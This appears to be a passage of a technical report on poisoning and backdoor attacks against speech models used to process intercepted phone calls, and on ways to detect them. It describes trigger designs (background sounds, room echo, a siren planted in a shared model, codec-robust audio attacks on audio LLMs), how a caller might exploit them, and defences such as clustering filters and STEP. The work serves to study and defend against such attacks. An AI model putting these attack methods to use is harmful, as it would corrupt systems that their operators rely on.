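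The important factor then is how much the distortion varies from call to call. One person may use a wideband connection at home, a narrowband one in the countryside and an internet app at work. The channel can even change mid-sentence, since wideband AMR allows a new bit rate every 20 milliseconds.

Suppose a caller adds a hissing sound between 5 and 7 kHz to 100 calls, of which 40 are wideband and 60 narrowband. Only the 40 wideband recordings contain the sound, so the model also learns from the other 60 to link the caller's name with calls that lack it. If the proportion of wideband calls stays the same, even a perfectly learned trigger can work on at most 40% of later calls. A sound within the narrowband range would reach all 100 recordings, though it would not be identical in all of them.

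Moderate variation between channels might even help the attack. A model trained on a sound recorded through several channels has to rely on what those versions have in common, so it is more likely to recognise the sound through another one. If all the poisoned calls used the same unusual connection, the model might learn the sound of the connection instead of the trigger, and the trigger would stop working when the caller changed phones.

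Converting all calls to narrowband before training would remove triggers above 4 kHz. But it would also make the recordings more alike, which could make a trigger at lower frequencies easier to learn. Wideband calls would lose some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another.

### Compression as a defence

Two studies from 2026 suggest that it is unwise to rely on codecs to destroy planted sounds, even though codecs throw away detail. Both studies concern altered recordings that fool a finished model, not poisoning.

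Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, altered recordings so that a language model that takes audio directly would give an answer chosen by the attacker. Alterations made in the usual way succeeded at most 26% of the time after Opus compression, even though the researchers had optimised them to withstand it. Alterations mostly confined to the parts of the sound that codecs try to preserve, with 88.4% of their energy below 4 kHz, succeeded 85.5% of the time on average at moderate bit rates.

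On one model, the attack's success rate in a simulated banking call fell from 82% at a high Opus bit rate to 36% at the lowest, and on another model the AAC codec stopped nearly all the attacks on speech. The researchers prepared the alterations with full access to each model, which a tapped caller lacks, and the alterations did not transfer to the other models. Still, the study undermines the general claim that compression cleans a recording, since a codec removes only what its designers judged listeners would not miss.

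Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied codecs that are themselves neural networks. Faint alterations to recordings raised the word error rate of the speech recogniser Whisper from about 5% to 38%, and passing the altered recordings through a neural codec lowered it to between 9% and 11%. When the researchers designed the attack to account for the codec, error rates rose substantially at many settings, and the compression level that had seemed best mostly lost its advantage.

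Phone codecs may still spoil the faint, computed sounds in some of the poisoning experiments, such as the edits that Aghakhani and colleagues spread over hundreds of recordings. A whistle or a disguised voice doesn't depend on such fine detail, and compression strong enough to remove either would probably make the speech hard to use. Even milder compression can increase recognition errors. In tests by Prescott and colleagues, compressing altered recordings raised the word error rate of another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, from 10.1% to 16.7% with Opus and 17.5% with MP3.

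## Can background noise or a room act as the trigger?

Background noise can act as the trigger. If a passing lorry can be heard in fifty of a caller's earlier calls, the model may have learned to treat that sound as the trigger. This would suit the caller, who would need no equipment and would give an analyst nothing odd to notice. Background noise can also hide a different trigger from the model. If the caller had added a whistle to those fifty calls, a lorry passing during a later call might drown out the whistle, and the model would respond as if nobody had whistled.

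Masking is a bigger problem for short triggers than for long ones, since a brief loud noise can cover a click but not a whole conversation. Krčo and colleagues used Judi Dench's voice as the trigger for a backdoor, which still usually worked in noise, presumably because the trigger lasts as long as she is speaking.

### Sounds that can occur at any moment

Some early audio triggers sat at a fixed point in the recording, such as the end. A caller can't control where a trigger falls in a recording, because the operator decides where to cut up the call. In 2022, Shi and colleagues published a position-independent attack. According to *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024), the attacker moved the trigger to a different point on each pass through the training data, so the model could not rely on timing. The triggers were short computer-generated sounds that imitated everyday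 ones, such as footsteps and engines.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Devil in the Room* that the method adjusts the trigger and the model together, so the attacker has to know the model's design and run the training. They rebuilt the attack with sounds lasting a fifth of a second and tested it through the air on six models, where it succeeded between 35% and 98% of the time. Volunteers identified 74% of the recordings with these sounds as poisoned, though the rebuilt version may not have imitated everyday sounds as well as the original.

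Liu and colleagues, also in 2022, used background sound as the trigger. They called their attack an opportunistic backdoor, meaning one that can fire when a suitable sound happens to occur. Bartolini and colleagues report that it worked despite variation between settings, but only in simulated experiments. They also describe an attack triggered by bird calls, rain and whistles. Its designers argued that people ignore such sounds and that a fault is harder to explain when the backdoor is activated by chance.

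A trigger that activates by chance helps someone who wants to cause general confusion. It is much less useful to a caller who wants the software to miss one particular call, because the caller can't choose when it rains. All three attacks were also on keyword spotters, so they don't show that rain could hide a name from a transcript search.

### A room's echo as the trigger

Every room changes the sounds made in it. If somebody claps once, a microphone across the room picks up the clap, then a few distinct reflections from the nearest surfaces, then a dense tail of weaker ones. This pattern is roughly the room's impulse response, and it depends on where the person and the microphone are. Speech is like a long series of tiny claps of different strengths, each followed by the same pattern of echoes:

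$$y(t)=\sum_k h(k)\,x(t-k)$$

Here $x$ is the speech, $y$ is the sound that reaches the microphone, and $h(k)$ is the strength of the echo that arrives after a delay $k$. If $h$ were 1 at zero delay, 0.5 at 10 milliseconds and 0.2 at 25 milliseconds, the recording would contain the speech, a copy at half strength delayed by 10 milliseconds, and a copy at one-fifth strength delayed by 25 milliseconds. A real room produces thousands of copies.

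Chen and colleagues used this pattern as the trigger in an attack called TrojanRoom. Once the backdoor is in the model, the attacker only has to talk in the right room, because the room adds the trigger to their speech.

The attacker cannot openly measure the room beforehand, so the method estimates its echo from its size, its wall materials and the positions of the speaker and microphone. One of the estimates is the reverberation time, which is how long the sound energy takes to fall to a millionth of its starting value:

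$$RT_{60}=\frac{24\ln(10)\,V}{-c\,S\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

$V$ is the room's volume, $S$ the total area of its surfaces, $c$ the speed of sound and $\alpha$ the average share of sound energy that the surfaces absorb. One of the test rooms measured 6.80 by 5.85 by 2.70 metres. For that room, the formula gives about 0.52 seconds if the surfaces absorb 20% of the sound and 0.23 seconds if they absorb 40%. Soft furnishings can therefore change the trigger substantially.

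A neural network then generates many slightly different impulse responses that fit the estimates. The attacker applies them to training recordings from outside the model's list of known commands or speakers, and relabels those recordings as the target. This happens during data augmentation, when developers often add artificial echo. Clean recordings receive echoes from other rooms and keep their correct labels, so the model has to learn one room's echo rather than echo in general.

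The attacker could be someone who publishes a speech dataset, an employee of the company that builds the system, or the company itself. Chen and colleagues say the attacker can access only the training data, but this includes the labels and some influence over how the augmentation works. In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training recordings. Good results required poisoning at least 5% for speaker recognition and 6% for command recognition.

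Chen and colleagues tested six models in five rooms, using a loudspeaker in place of a person. The attack's average success rate ranged from 92.85% to 98.52% for speech commands and from 97.41% to 100% for speaker recognition. Accuracy on other speech stayed within three percentage points of the unpoisoned models.

The abstract gives these results as over 92% and over 97% at a distance of more than 5 metres. In the main tests, however, the loudspeaker was only 1.5 metres from the microphone. The longer distances come from a separate test at 41 positions in one room, where success ranged from 63.4% to 97.8% for commands and from 86.1% to 99.9% for speakers. The attack worked well across the room and was weakest near the microphone, where the voice is much stronger than its echo.

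Most people hold a phone very close to their mouth, which makes the echo far weaker still. The power of the direct sound falls with the square of the distance, while the dense tail of echoes is about equally strong throughout a room. Moving a microphone from 1.5 metres away to 5 centimetres therefore strengthens the voice relative to the echo by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{150}{5}\right)^2=900$$

or about 30 dB. In their first trial, Chen and colleagues even used speech recorded at 20 centimetres as their examples without the trigger. A room could probably act as a trigger on a speakerphone call, but hardly on an ordinary one.

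Five volunteers whose recordings were not in the training data also tried the attack with their own voices, from 1.5 metres. On average, they succeeded 43.39% to 95.05% of the time against the command models and 85.71% to 100% against the speaker models. Their success makes the attack more practical but casts doubt on how selective it is, because it was meant to leave ordinary users unaffected. A speaker model with this backdoor might identify any stranger who talked in that room as the target.

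The trigger also depends on the room staying much the same. Adding or removing a few chairs made little difference to the success rate, people walking around lowered it slightly, and rearranging all the furniture lowered it a lot. In simulated tests, a model poisoned for one room responded in a similar room 36.7% to 68.8% of the time for commands and 41.7% to 91.7% for speakers.

A telephone's limited bandwidth would probably not remove the echo. When Chen and colleagues kept only frequencies between 500 Hz and 3 kHz, a narrower range than most phone lines carry, the attack's success rate stayed above 75% for commands and 99% for speakers. They used a filter rather than a real call, so the test did not include codecs or noise suppression.

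If a caller always used speakerphone in the same kitchen, a model trained with correct labels might link that room to the caller's name, much as it might link recurring birdsong. TrojanRoom makes this more plausible by showing that networks can distinguish one room from many others. But its model had to use the echo to predict the false labels, while a model trained with correct labels can already predict them from the caller's voice.

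### Horns and finger snaps in a transcriber

Bartolini and colleagues tested environmental triggers on full transcription. In their scenario, a laboratory fine-tunes Whisper on a dataset published by an attacker, so that the model can take spoken instructions for a robotic vehicle. Seven people recorded 100 instructions each. The researchers expanded 560 of those recordings into a training set of 1,700 by adding industrial and laboratory noise.

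The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm in two lengths. The attacker added a trigger to the beginning or end of some recordings and a phrase such as "shut down" to their transcripts. With 5% of the training set (85 recordings) poisoned, every trigger produced its phrase about 90% of the time when it came before or after speech. The poisoning changed the word error rate on clean speech by less than half a percentage point.

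The hydraulic lift did much worse when played by itself, barely reaching 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suggest that it sounded too much like the industrial noise in the clean training recordings. If so, a model has trouble learning a trigger that resembles sounds that also appear in its training data with correct transcripts, and a caller who relied on traffic noise would have the same problem.

The tests also placed the triggers within industrial noise and unintelligible background talk, but the paper does not report how loud the noise was compared with the trigger. All the tests used digital files. The model was the smallest version of Whisper, fine-tuned on a narrow set of instructions, so 85 recordings would probably have less effect on a transcriber trained on thousands of hours of conversation.

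The attack adds words to a transcript, so a car horn on a tapped line could cause a false keyword match if someone had falsified the training transcripts. Bartolini and colleagues did not test whether a horn could make the model omit a word the speaker said.

### Removing everything that isn't speech

An operator could try to cut out such triggers with voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sound. Bartolini and colleagues used Silero VAD, which splits a recording into very short pieces and scores each one for how likely it is to contain speech. They discarded the low-scoring pieces, joined the rest and sent the result to the poisoned Whisper model.

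This almost stopped the finger snap and the hydraulic lift from working as triggers. It worked less well on the horn and the alarms, especially when they followed speech or occurred over background talk. In the worst case, a horn after a sentence still succeeded about 60% of the time, down from 90%. The program takes earlier pieces of audio into account when it scores a new one, so a long stretch of speech may have made the horn look like more speech.

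Filtering also removed some of what people said. The word error rate rose from 1% to as much as 9.5% with the most aggressive filtering, and to 4% with the compromise Bartolini and colleagues preferred. Even 4% might be too high for an operator searching for a short name. Other researchers had already found that speech detection failed to stop a backdoor triggered by added silence, although Bartolini and colleagues think better tuning might have helped.

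These tests applied the filter only to recordings sent to the finished model. An operator who also filtered the training recordings could stop the model from learning some triggers. But cutting out pieces of a recording can't remove a horn that sounds while somebody is talking without also removing the words. On calls, a dog's barking is therefore easier to filter out if it happens between sentences than if it continues throughout.

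### A siren in a shared model

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) describes the most recent of these attacks, which starts with the model instead of the recordings. It targets general speech models that developers download and adapt. These models convert sound into lists of numbers that capture words, voices and emotions, and a developer then trains a small additional network to turn those numbers into transcripts or speaker names.

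The attacker downloads a clean model, trains it further on other speech and republishes it. During this training, half the recordings have a siren mixed in at a random point. For those recordings, the attacker pushes the model's output $\hat o$ towards one fixed list of numbers $v$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,D(\hat o,v)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two lists, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ keeps the model useful for speech without a siren, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two aims. If every recording with a siren produced exactly $v$, the numbers would contain no information about who was speaking or what they said. The attacker doesn't need to know what the developer will build.

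Yun and colleagues tested nine tasks. The results below cover the HuBERT model on the five tasks closest to intercept work, with speech ten times as powerful as the siren (10 dB).

| Task and measure | Original model with siren | Backdoored model without siren | Backdoored model with siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
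| Speaker identification, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Diarisation, error rate | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

The original model still identified speakers well when a siren was playing, so the siren masking the voice explains very little of the damage. Barks, flutes and oboes also worked as triggers. The backdoor slightly reduced accuracy on recordings without a siren, where the original model identified 81.9% of speakers, five points more than the backdoored one.

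This attack would suit an evasive caller better than the attacks that insert a chosen phrase, because a transcript with nearly every word wrong would rarely match a keyword search. But no caller could plant the backdoor by making calls, because someone has to alter the model itself and persuade the operator to use it. The backdoor survived ordinary adaptation with 10 hours of transcribed speech. Much longer training of the whole model, on at least 80 hours, brought the error rate with the siren below 20%.

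Yun and colleagues also tested a quieter siren, with the speech 20 dB above it, or a hundred times as powerful. The error rate fell to 53.7% if the attacker had trained the backdoor with speech 10 dB above the siren, but was 93.4% if the attacker had trained it with the quieter siren. A trigger can therefore be fairly faint if the model has learned it at that level.

They then played the speech and siren to a laptop from one metre away, in a room where the sound level rose from about 60 dB to 80 dB during playback. The siren lasted one second and sounded about as loud as the speech. With separate loudspeakers for the two sounds, the backdoored model's word error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for the original. The original model's rate was 15.3% without the siren, so the siren masked the speech more noticeably here than in the digital test.

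None of these three groups reports a test on telephone speech. A phone line would probably distort a siren or a bark more than it would distort the synthetic voice that Guo and colleagues played over one.

### Rare sounds and common sounds

A caller who relies on existing background sounds as the trigger faces a trade-off. A rare sound gives the model few examples to learn from, while a common one also occurs in other people's correctly labelled calls, from which the model learns that the sound has little to do with this caller.

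Suppose an operator trains a speaker model on 10,000 correctly labeled calls, including 50 by one caller. An unusual clock chimes in two of that caller's calls, a dog barks in 20 and traffic is audible in 40. Among the other 9,950 calls, none has the clock, 100 have a barking dog and 30% have traffic.

| Sound | Caller's calls with the sound | Other people's calls with it | Caller's share of all calls with it |
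|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual clock | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Barking dog | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Traffic | 40 | 2,985 | 1.3% |

The caller makes 0.5% of all calls. Traffic in the background raises the chance that a call is theirs, but only to 1.3%. The clock occurs only in this caller's recordings, but in just two of them. The dog is the best compromise, though five out of six calls with a dog would still come from other people. In another 10,000 calls with the same mix of sounds, 100 would contain other people's dogs and could trigger whatever the model had learned.

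The experiments mostly avoid this trade-off because the attackers chose how many recordings to poison and usually chose a trigger that was missing from the clean ones.

A network may learn one dog's bark rather than barking in general, much as TrojanRoom's models learned one room. That would reduce accidental activation but also make the trigger easier to lose, as happened when Chen and colleagues rearranged the furniture.

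Ambient sound is even harder to link to a keyword. Traffic in the background of a call accompanies every word the caller says, so it doesn't become linked to one surname. To create that link, the caller would have to make the sound mainly when saying the name, so it would no longer be ambient.

Combining two common sounds in an unusual order might get around the trade-off. Yun and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%, but the rate stayed between 11.9% and 14.9% with either sound alone or with the bark first. A caller could play such a pair in all 50 calls, and probably nobody else would. But if the calls were labeled correctly, the model would mostly learn to link the pair to the caller's own name, and an analyst who heard a beep and then a bark in every call might get suspicious.

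## How can operators find and remove this poisoning?

An operator who still has the training recordings can look for poisoned ones, remove them and retrain the model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that this requires access to the collected data. An agency that receives only a finished model from a partner has to test or repair the model directly.

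### Looking for odd groups in the training data

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network can give two recordings the same label for different reasons. If an attacker adds a click to recordings of "right" and relabels them "left", the network still detects both the word "right" and the click. Genuine recordings of "left" produce a different pattern of activations in the network.

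The operator trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training recording through it and saves the output of the last hidden layer. Then, for each label separately, the operator reduces each saved output to about ten numbers and uses a clustering program to sort the recordings into two groups. The program produces two groups even when the data is clean, so the operator still has to decide whether one of them is poison.

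The relative size of the two groups within a label is a quick guide to whether it is poisoned. In tests on handwritten digits with 15% poison, one group held about 15% of a poisoned label's images, while clean labels split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. A slower check is to train a new model without the suspect group and have it label that group. If the model mostly chooses a different label, the group is probably poisoned. The clustering used no trusted data and separated nearly all the poison from clean data in two image collections and one collection of film reviews.

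On tapped lines, the recordings under one label can split into two groups for reasons other than poisoning. If a woman's sister makes a fifth of the calls from her phone, the recordings under the woman's name might split 80/20, which would be a useful warning. But they might split the same way if the woman makes a fifth of her own calls over a radio link. And if a caller whistles in 70% of their calls, the smaller group is the clean one, so an operator who deleted the smaller group would remove the wrong calls.

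Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score recordings individually instead of sorting them into groups. Let $r_i$ be the network's internal description of recording $i$, and $\bar r$ the average description for its label. The operator finds the direction $v$ in which the descriptions under that label vary most, and computes

$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

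Poisoned recordings that lie far from the rest increase the data's variation in their direction. This shifts $v$, the direction of greatest variation, towards them and gives them the highest scores. The operator removes the highest-scoring recordings and retrains the model. On a collection of small photographs, 250 poisoned images (5% of one label) created a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time, and this method often removed every poisoned image.

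The operator has to guess the largest number of poisoned recordings a label might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With 100 recordings per speaker and a guess of ten, it removes 15% of the training set, most of it clean.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

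where the two $\mu$ are the average descriptions of clean and poisoned recordings, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either kind varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. At a share of 5% the averages have to be about 11$\sigma$ apart, and at 0.5% about 35$\sigma$. The method can succeed with less separation, but the proof no longer covers it. Poison that resembles ordinary speech makes the left-hand side smaller, and a caller who supplies only a few recordings makes the right-hand side larger.

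In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images lay so close to genuine images with the same label that spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even when the researchers specified which label to inspect. The master voice that Guo and colleagues built from ordinary speakers' embeddings mostly escaped activation clustering for the same reason. Activation clustering can also raise false alarms. In *PiDAn* (2022), another study of images, a threshold that caught more than half of the poisoned labels also flagged about half of the clean ones.

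### A test on spoken commands

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues tried both methods on speech. They added a quiet clap to about 5,400 one-word clips from Speech Commands and relabelled the clips "left". They then filtered the training set in several ways and trained a new classifier each time.

| Filter | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
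|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random removal | 29.78% | 30.04% | 99.51% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| Thebaud and colleagues' filter | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |

The two older methods did very badly, but the test conditions were unfavorable to them. Both assume that poisoned clips are the minority, whereas about 60% of the clips labeled "left" were poisoned, because the training set had only 3,577 genuine ones.

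Thebaud and colleagues developed a filter that trains a network on the clips without their labels and sorts them into 1,000 clusters. If most clips in a cluster have the same label, the filter discards the rest. A "right" relabelled "left" still sounds like "right", so it tends to be grouped with clips labelled "right" and discarded. The filter worked about as well against a whistle as against a clap, but when the trigger was a dog's bark, the attack still succeeded 22.06% of the time after filtering. When the clap was five times louder, the filter removed almost no poison and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time, probably because the clips with claps formed their own clusters, where most were labelled "left".

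A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned clip, because a few dozen in a training set of more than 85,000 were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply.

For intercepted calls, this kind of filter could help most with wrong labels. A brother's calls labelled with his sister's name should cluster with his other calls, if the operator has any. But if a caller whistles during their own correctly labelled calls, the sound and label don't conflict, so the filter won't flag those calls.

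### Keeping track of where recordings came from

If an operator records the line, date, network and label source for every training recording, they can later find all the calls from a suspect line and every model trained on them. Recording whether a person or a model supplied each label is especially useful. If an old recogniser turns out to have transcribed a surname as "garden", the operator can find and correct its transcripts without checking the others.

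Limiting how much audio each phone line contributes reduces a caller's influence before anyone suspects them. With a cap of 30 minutes per line, no line supplies more than 0.05% of a 1,000-hour training set. But a caller can still dominate a rare word. If 20 of the 50 clips of a nickname come from one caller, a 10% cap for each word keeps only three of them, and the operator loses about a third of the clips. No cap can reduce a caller's share of the recordings under their own name. A caller with several phones can also get around a per-line limit, and a per-speaker limit depends on the speaker recognition that the operator is trying to protect.

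The operator can also compare a model trained with a suspect source to one trained without it. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier defences of this kind because they need a lot of retraining and measure data by its effect on ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes.

Both objections have partial answers. If the operator has noticed a recurring sound on one line, they can add it to other people's test recordings and see whether it changes the answers of the model trained with that line but not those of a model trained without it. To search 1,000 lines without training 1,000 models, they can divide the lines into ten groups and train ten models, each without one group. If leaving out one group makes the problem disappear, they can divide that group into ten and repeat the process, then do the same once more. This takes 30 models if a single line is responsible. Two training runs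 on the same data also differ a little, so small differences between models are not evidence of poisoning.

### Checking a voiceprint before storing it

Enrolment is easier to check because the operator has to examine only a few recordings. Before averaging them, the software can compare every stretch of speech with every other to look for more than one voice.

In the earlier model of call-to-call variation, with $m=0.7$, two calls by the same person score 0.49 against each other on average, and two calls by unrelated people score about 0.05. Suppose an operator is about to enrol a man from ten calls, three of which are his brother's, and the brothers' voices are no more alike than strangers'. If each call is scored against the average of the other nine, the man's calls get about 0.58 and his brother's about 0.23, so the brother's calls stand out. If each man made five of the calls, every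 call would score about 0.43 and none would stand out. Comparing the calls in pairs would still reveal two groups, but it wouldn't show which group belongs to the phone's owner.

Real brothers sound more alike than this, and a radio link can make one person sound like two. The check would also miss an ultrasonic sound like the one Li, Ze and colleagues used to pollute voiceprints if it was present on every call, because the calls would match each other.

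Requiring calls from separate dates and devices helps with some of those cases. A visitor who borrowed the phone for an afternoon could not supply most of the voiceprint, and an attacker who plays a sound near the microphone would have to do it repeatedly on different phones. The rule would not stop a friend who joins every call, and it is hard to apply to someone who uses one phone for a week and throws it away. The operator might keep a provisional voiceprint of that person and prevent the software from updating it automatically. None of the studies described here measures how well these enrolment checks work.

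### Repairing a finished model

An operator who cannot retrain from scratch can prune the network and then train it further on clean speech. In Chen and colleagues' version, the operator prunes inactive parts of the network until accuracy on trusted recordings has fallen by an agreed amount, then trains the rest on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy.

Attempts to remove these backdoors have had mixed results so far. Pruning only partly disabled the emotional triggers that Schoof and colleagues had planted, and Krčo and colleagues found that further training removed a backdoor from Whisper but sometimes left one working in Qwen2.5-Omni. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the repair worked. If the supposedly clean data comes from the same tapped lines, training on it may also teach the model the trigger again.

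### Testing each recording as it arrives

The operator can look for triggers in incoming audio without changing the model. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes STRIP-ViTA, which makes 100 copies of a recording, mixes a different clean recording into each and runs them all through the model. For an ordinary recording, the answers should become uncertain or vary between copies, but a strong trigger keeps the model confidently giving the attacker's answer.

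The method measures this with entropy. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$ for copy $n$, the average entropy over $N$ copies is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain every time, and 3.32 bits when a ten-word classifier gives all ten words equal probability. The operator measures entropy on clean recordings, chooses how many false alarms to tolerate, and flags any recording whose entropy is below the resulting threshold.

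Gao and colleagues tested this on ten spoken digits with a burst of noise as the trigger. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it missed 3.55% of the triggered recordings on one network and 5.45% on another, not counting recordings in which the trigger had not worked. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, it missed 8.05% and 9.25%, respectively.

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) controls how loud the added recordings are and then also tries to erase the trigger. Detection varied considerably, and in the worst case it missed 16.10% of triggered recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate. A second network then muted the times and frequencies where it predicted the trigger would be. The attack success rate fell below 10% in every test, but the model recognised the words in the cleaned recordings only 61% to 95% of the time. Accuracy also fell on clean recordings that went through the same process by mistake, by 36 percentage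 points in one test.

Mixing other speech into a recording finds triggers that overpower everything else. It works less well if the trigger is a mood or a room's echo, which the added speech can bury. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) therefore looks for triggers that are either suspiciously stable or suspiciously fragile.

STEP first mixes the recording with other people's speech at three strengths, five times each, and counts how often the model's answer changes. The answer should change often if the recording is ordinary, but hardly ever if it contains a strong trigger. STEP then makes 11 milder changes that leave the words and the speaker recognisable, such as adding noise or echo, removing high frequencies or altering the speed. The model's answer for an ordinary recording should mostly stay the same after these changes, but a delicate trigger may stop working, so that the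 model gives the correct answer again.

Each set of changes produces a profile of the recording. STEP learns what normal profiles look like from clean recordings and gives each new profile a score for how unusual it is. It then combines the scores:

$$s=(1-\beta)\,s_{\text{mild}}+\beta\,s_{\text{mixed}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mixed}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mild}}+1/\sigma^2_{\text{mixed}}}$$

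The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the two scores on clean recordings, so the steadier score gets more weight. If the variances were 0.01 for the mixed score and 0.04 for the mild one, the mixed score would get 80% of the weight. STEP needs only the model's predicted labels, not its probabilities, so an operator could use it on a bought system that outputs nothing else.

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on an x-vector model that identifies 251 LibriSpeech speakers. The table gives each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings it misses equals the share of clean recordings it falsely flags. STRIP-ViTA is based on STRIP.

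| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Raised pitch with a short sharp sound (PBSM) | 14.51% | 8.47% |
| Filter over the whole recording (JingleBack) | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Emotional voice (EmoBack) | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Average | 13.54% | 4.54% |

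On average, STEP scored a randomly chosen triggered recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 97.92% of the time. Both halves of the method contributed. With only the mixed speech, STEP's error rate on the emotional trigger was 45.30%, barely better than guessing. With only the mild changes, its error rate on the fixed tone was 17.47%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to STRIP, which got ten mixed copies per recording instead of the 100 that Gao and colleagues used.

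STEP also worked on other models. Its error rate was 3.59% on ECAPA-TDNN, 4.4% on an x-vector model for spoken commands, and 10.6% and 11.7% on two other command classifiers. It was 1.2% on a speaker verifier poisoned with Zhai and colleagues' cluster tones. Wang and colleagues played 180 triggered recordings through a loudspeaker to three phones in a meeting room, and STEP caught every one that fooled the model. This test covered only triggered recordings, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary ones STEP would have flagged in the same room.

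In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training recordings, which creates a strong backdoor. Gao and colleagues note that their method detects stronger attacks more easily. A caller's trigger would probably be weaker, so it would work less often but might also be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues didn't test triggers designed to evade STEP. They also didn't test full transcription, where the operator would have to compare whole transcripts instead of single answers.

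### What these checks would cost on intercepted speech

None of these researchers tested their defences on telephone conversations. They used images, written reviews, one-word commands and speech that was mostly read aloud, and even the loudspeaker test took place in one room.

False alarms add up quickly on a large system. At STEP's average error rate, an operator who checked 50,000 clean calls a day would flag about 2,270 of them. Keyword spotting would produce more false alarms because the software checks many short segments. An ordinary ten-minute call contains 600 one-second segments, and a 4.4% false-alarm rate would flag about 26 of them. STEP also has to run the model 26 extra times for each input. It would be more practical to check only the calls that already matter, such as those that match an important voiceprint.

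Most of these methods need clean speech as a baseline, ideally in the same dialect and over the same kind of line as the intercepts. STEP's reference recordings don't need transcripts or names, which makes them much cheaper than training data, but they must be free of triggers. The operator could pay local speakers to call each other over the same networks. Ordinary intercepts would be more realistic, but nobody can be sure they are clean.

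If the reference recordings cover too narrow a range of speech, the detector will treat unfamiliar speech as suspicious. The model's answer on a noisy call may change when the software adds a little more noise, as it would on a call with a fragile trigger. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 2% of mobile calls, but it also flags 40% of radio calls. In a set of 9,500 mobile calls and 500 radio calls, it would flag 190 mobile calls and 200 radio calls. Radio calls would be 5% of the total but more than half of those flagged. Deleting the flagged calls would remove 40% of the radio calls from the next training set. The new model would probably do worse on radio calls, which could make them look even more suspicious the next time. The same could happen to a rare dialect. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of line would reduce the problem, if the operator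 had enough clean calls of each kind.
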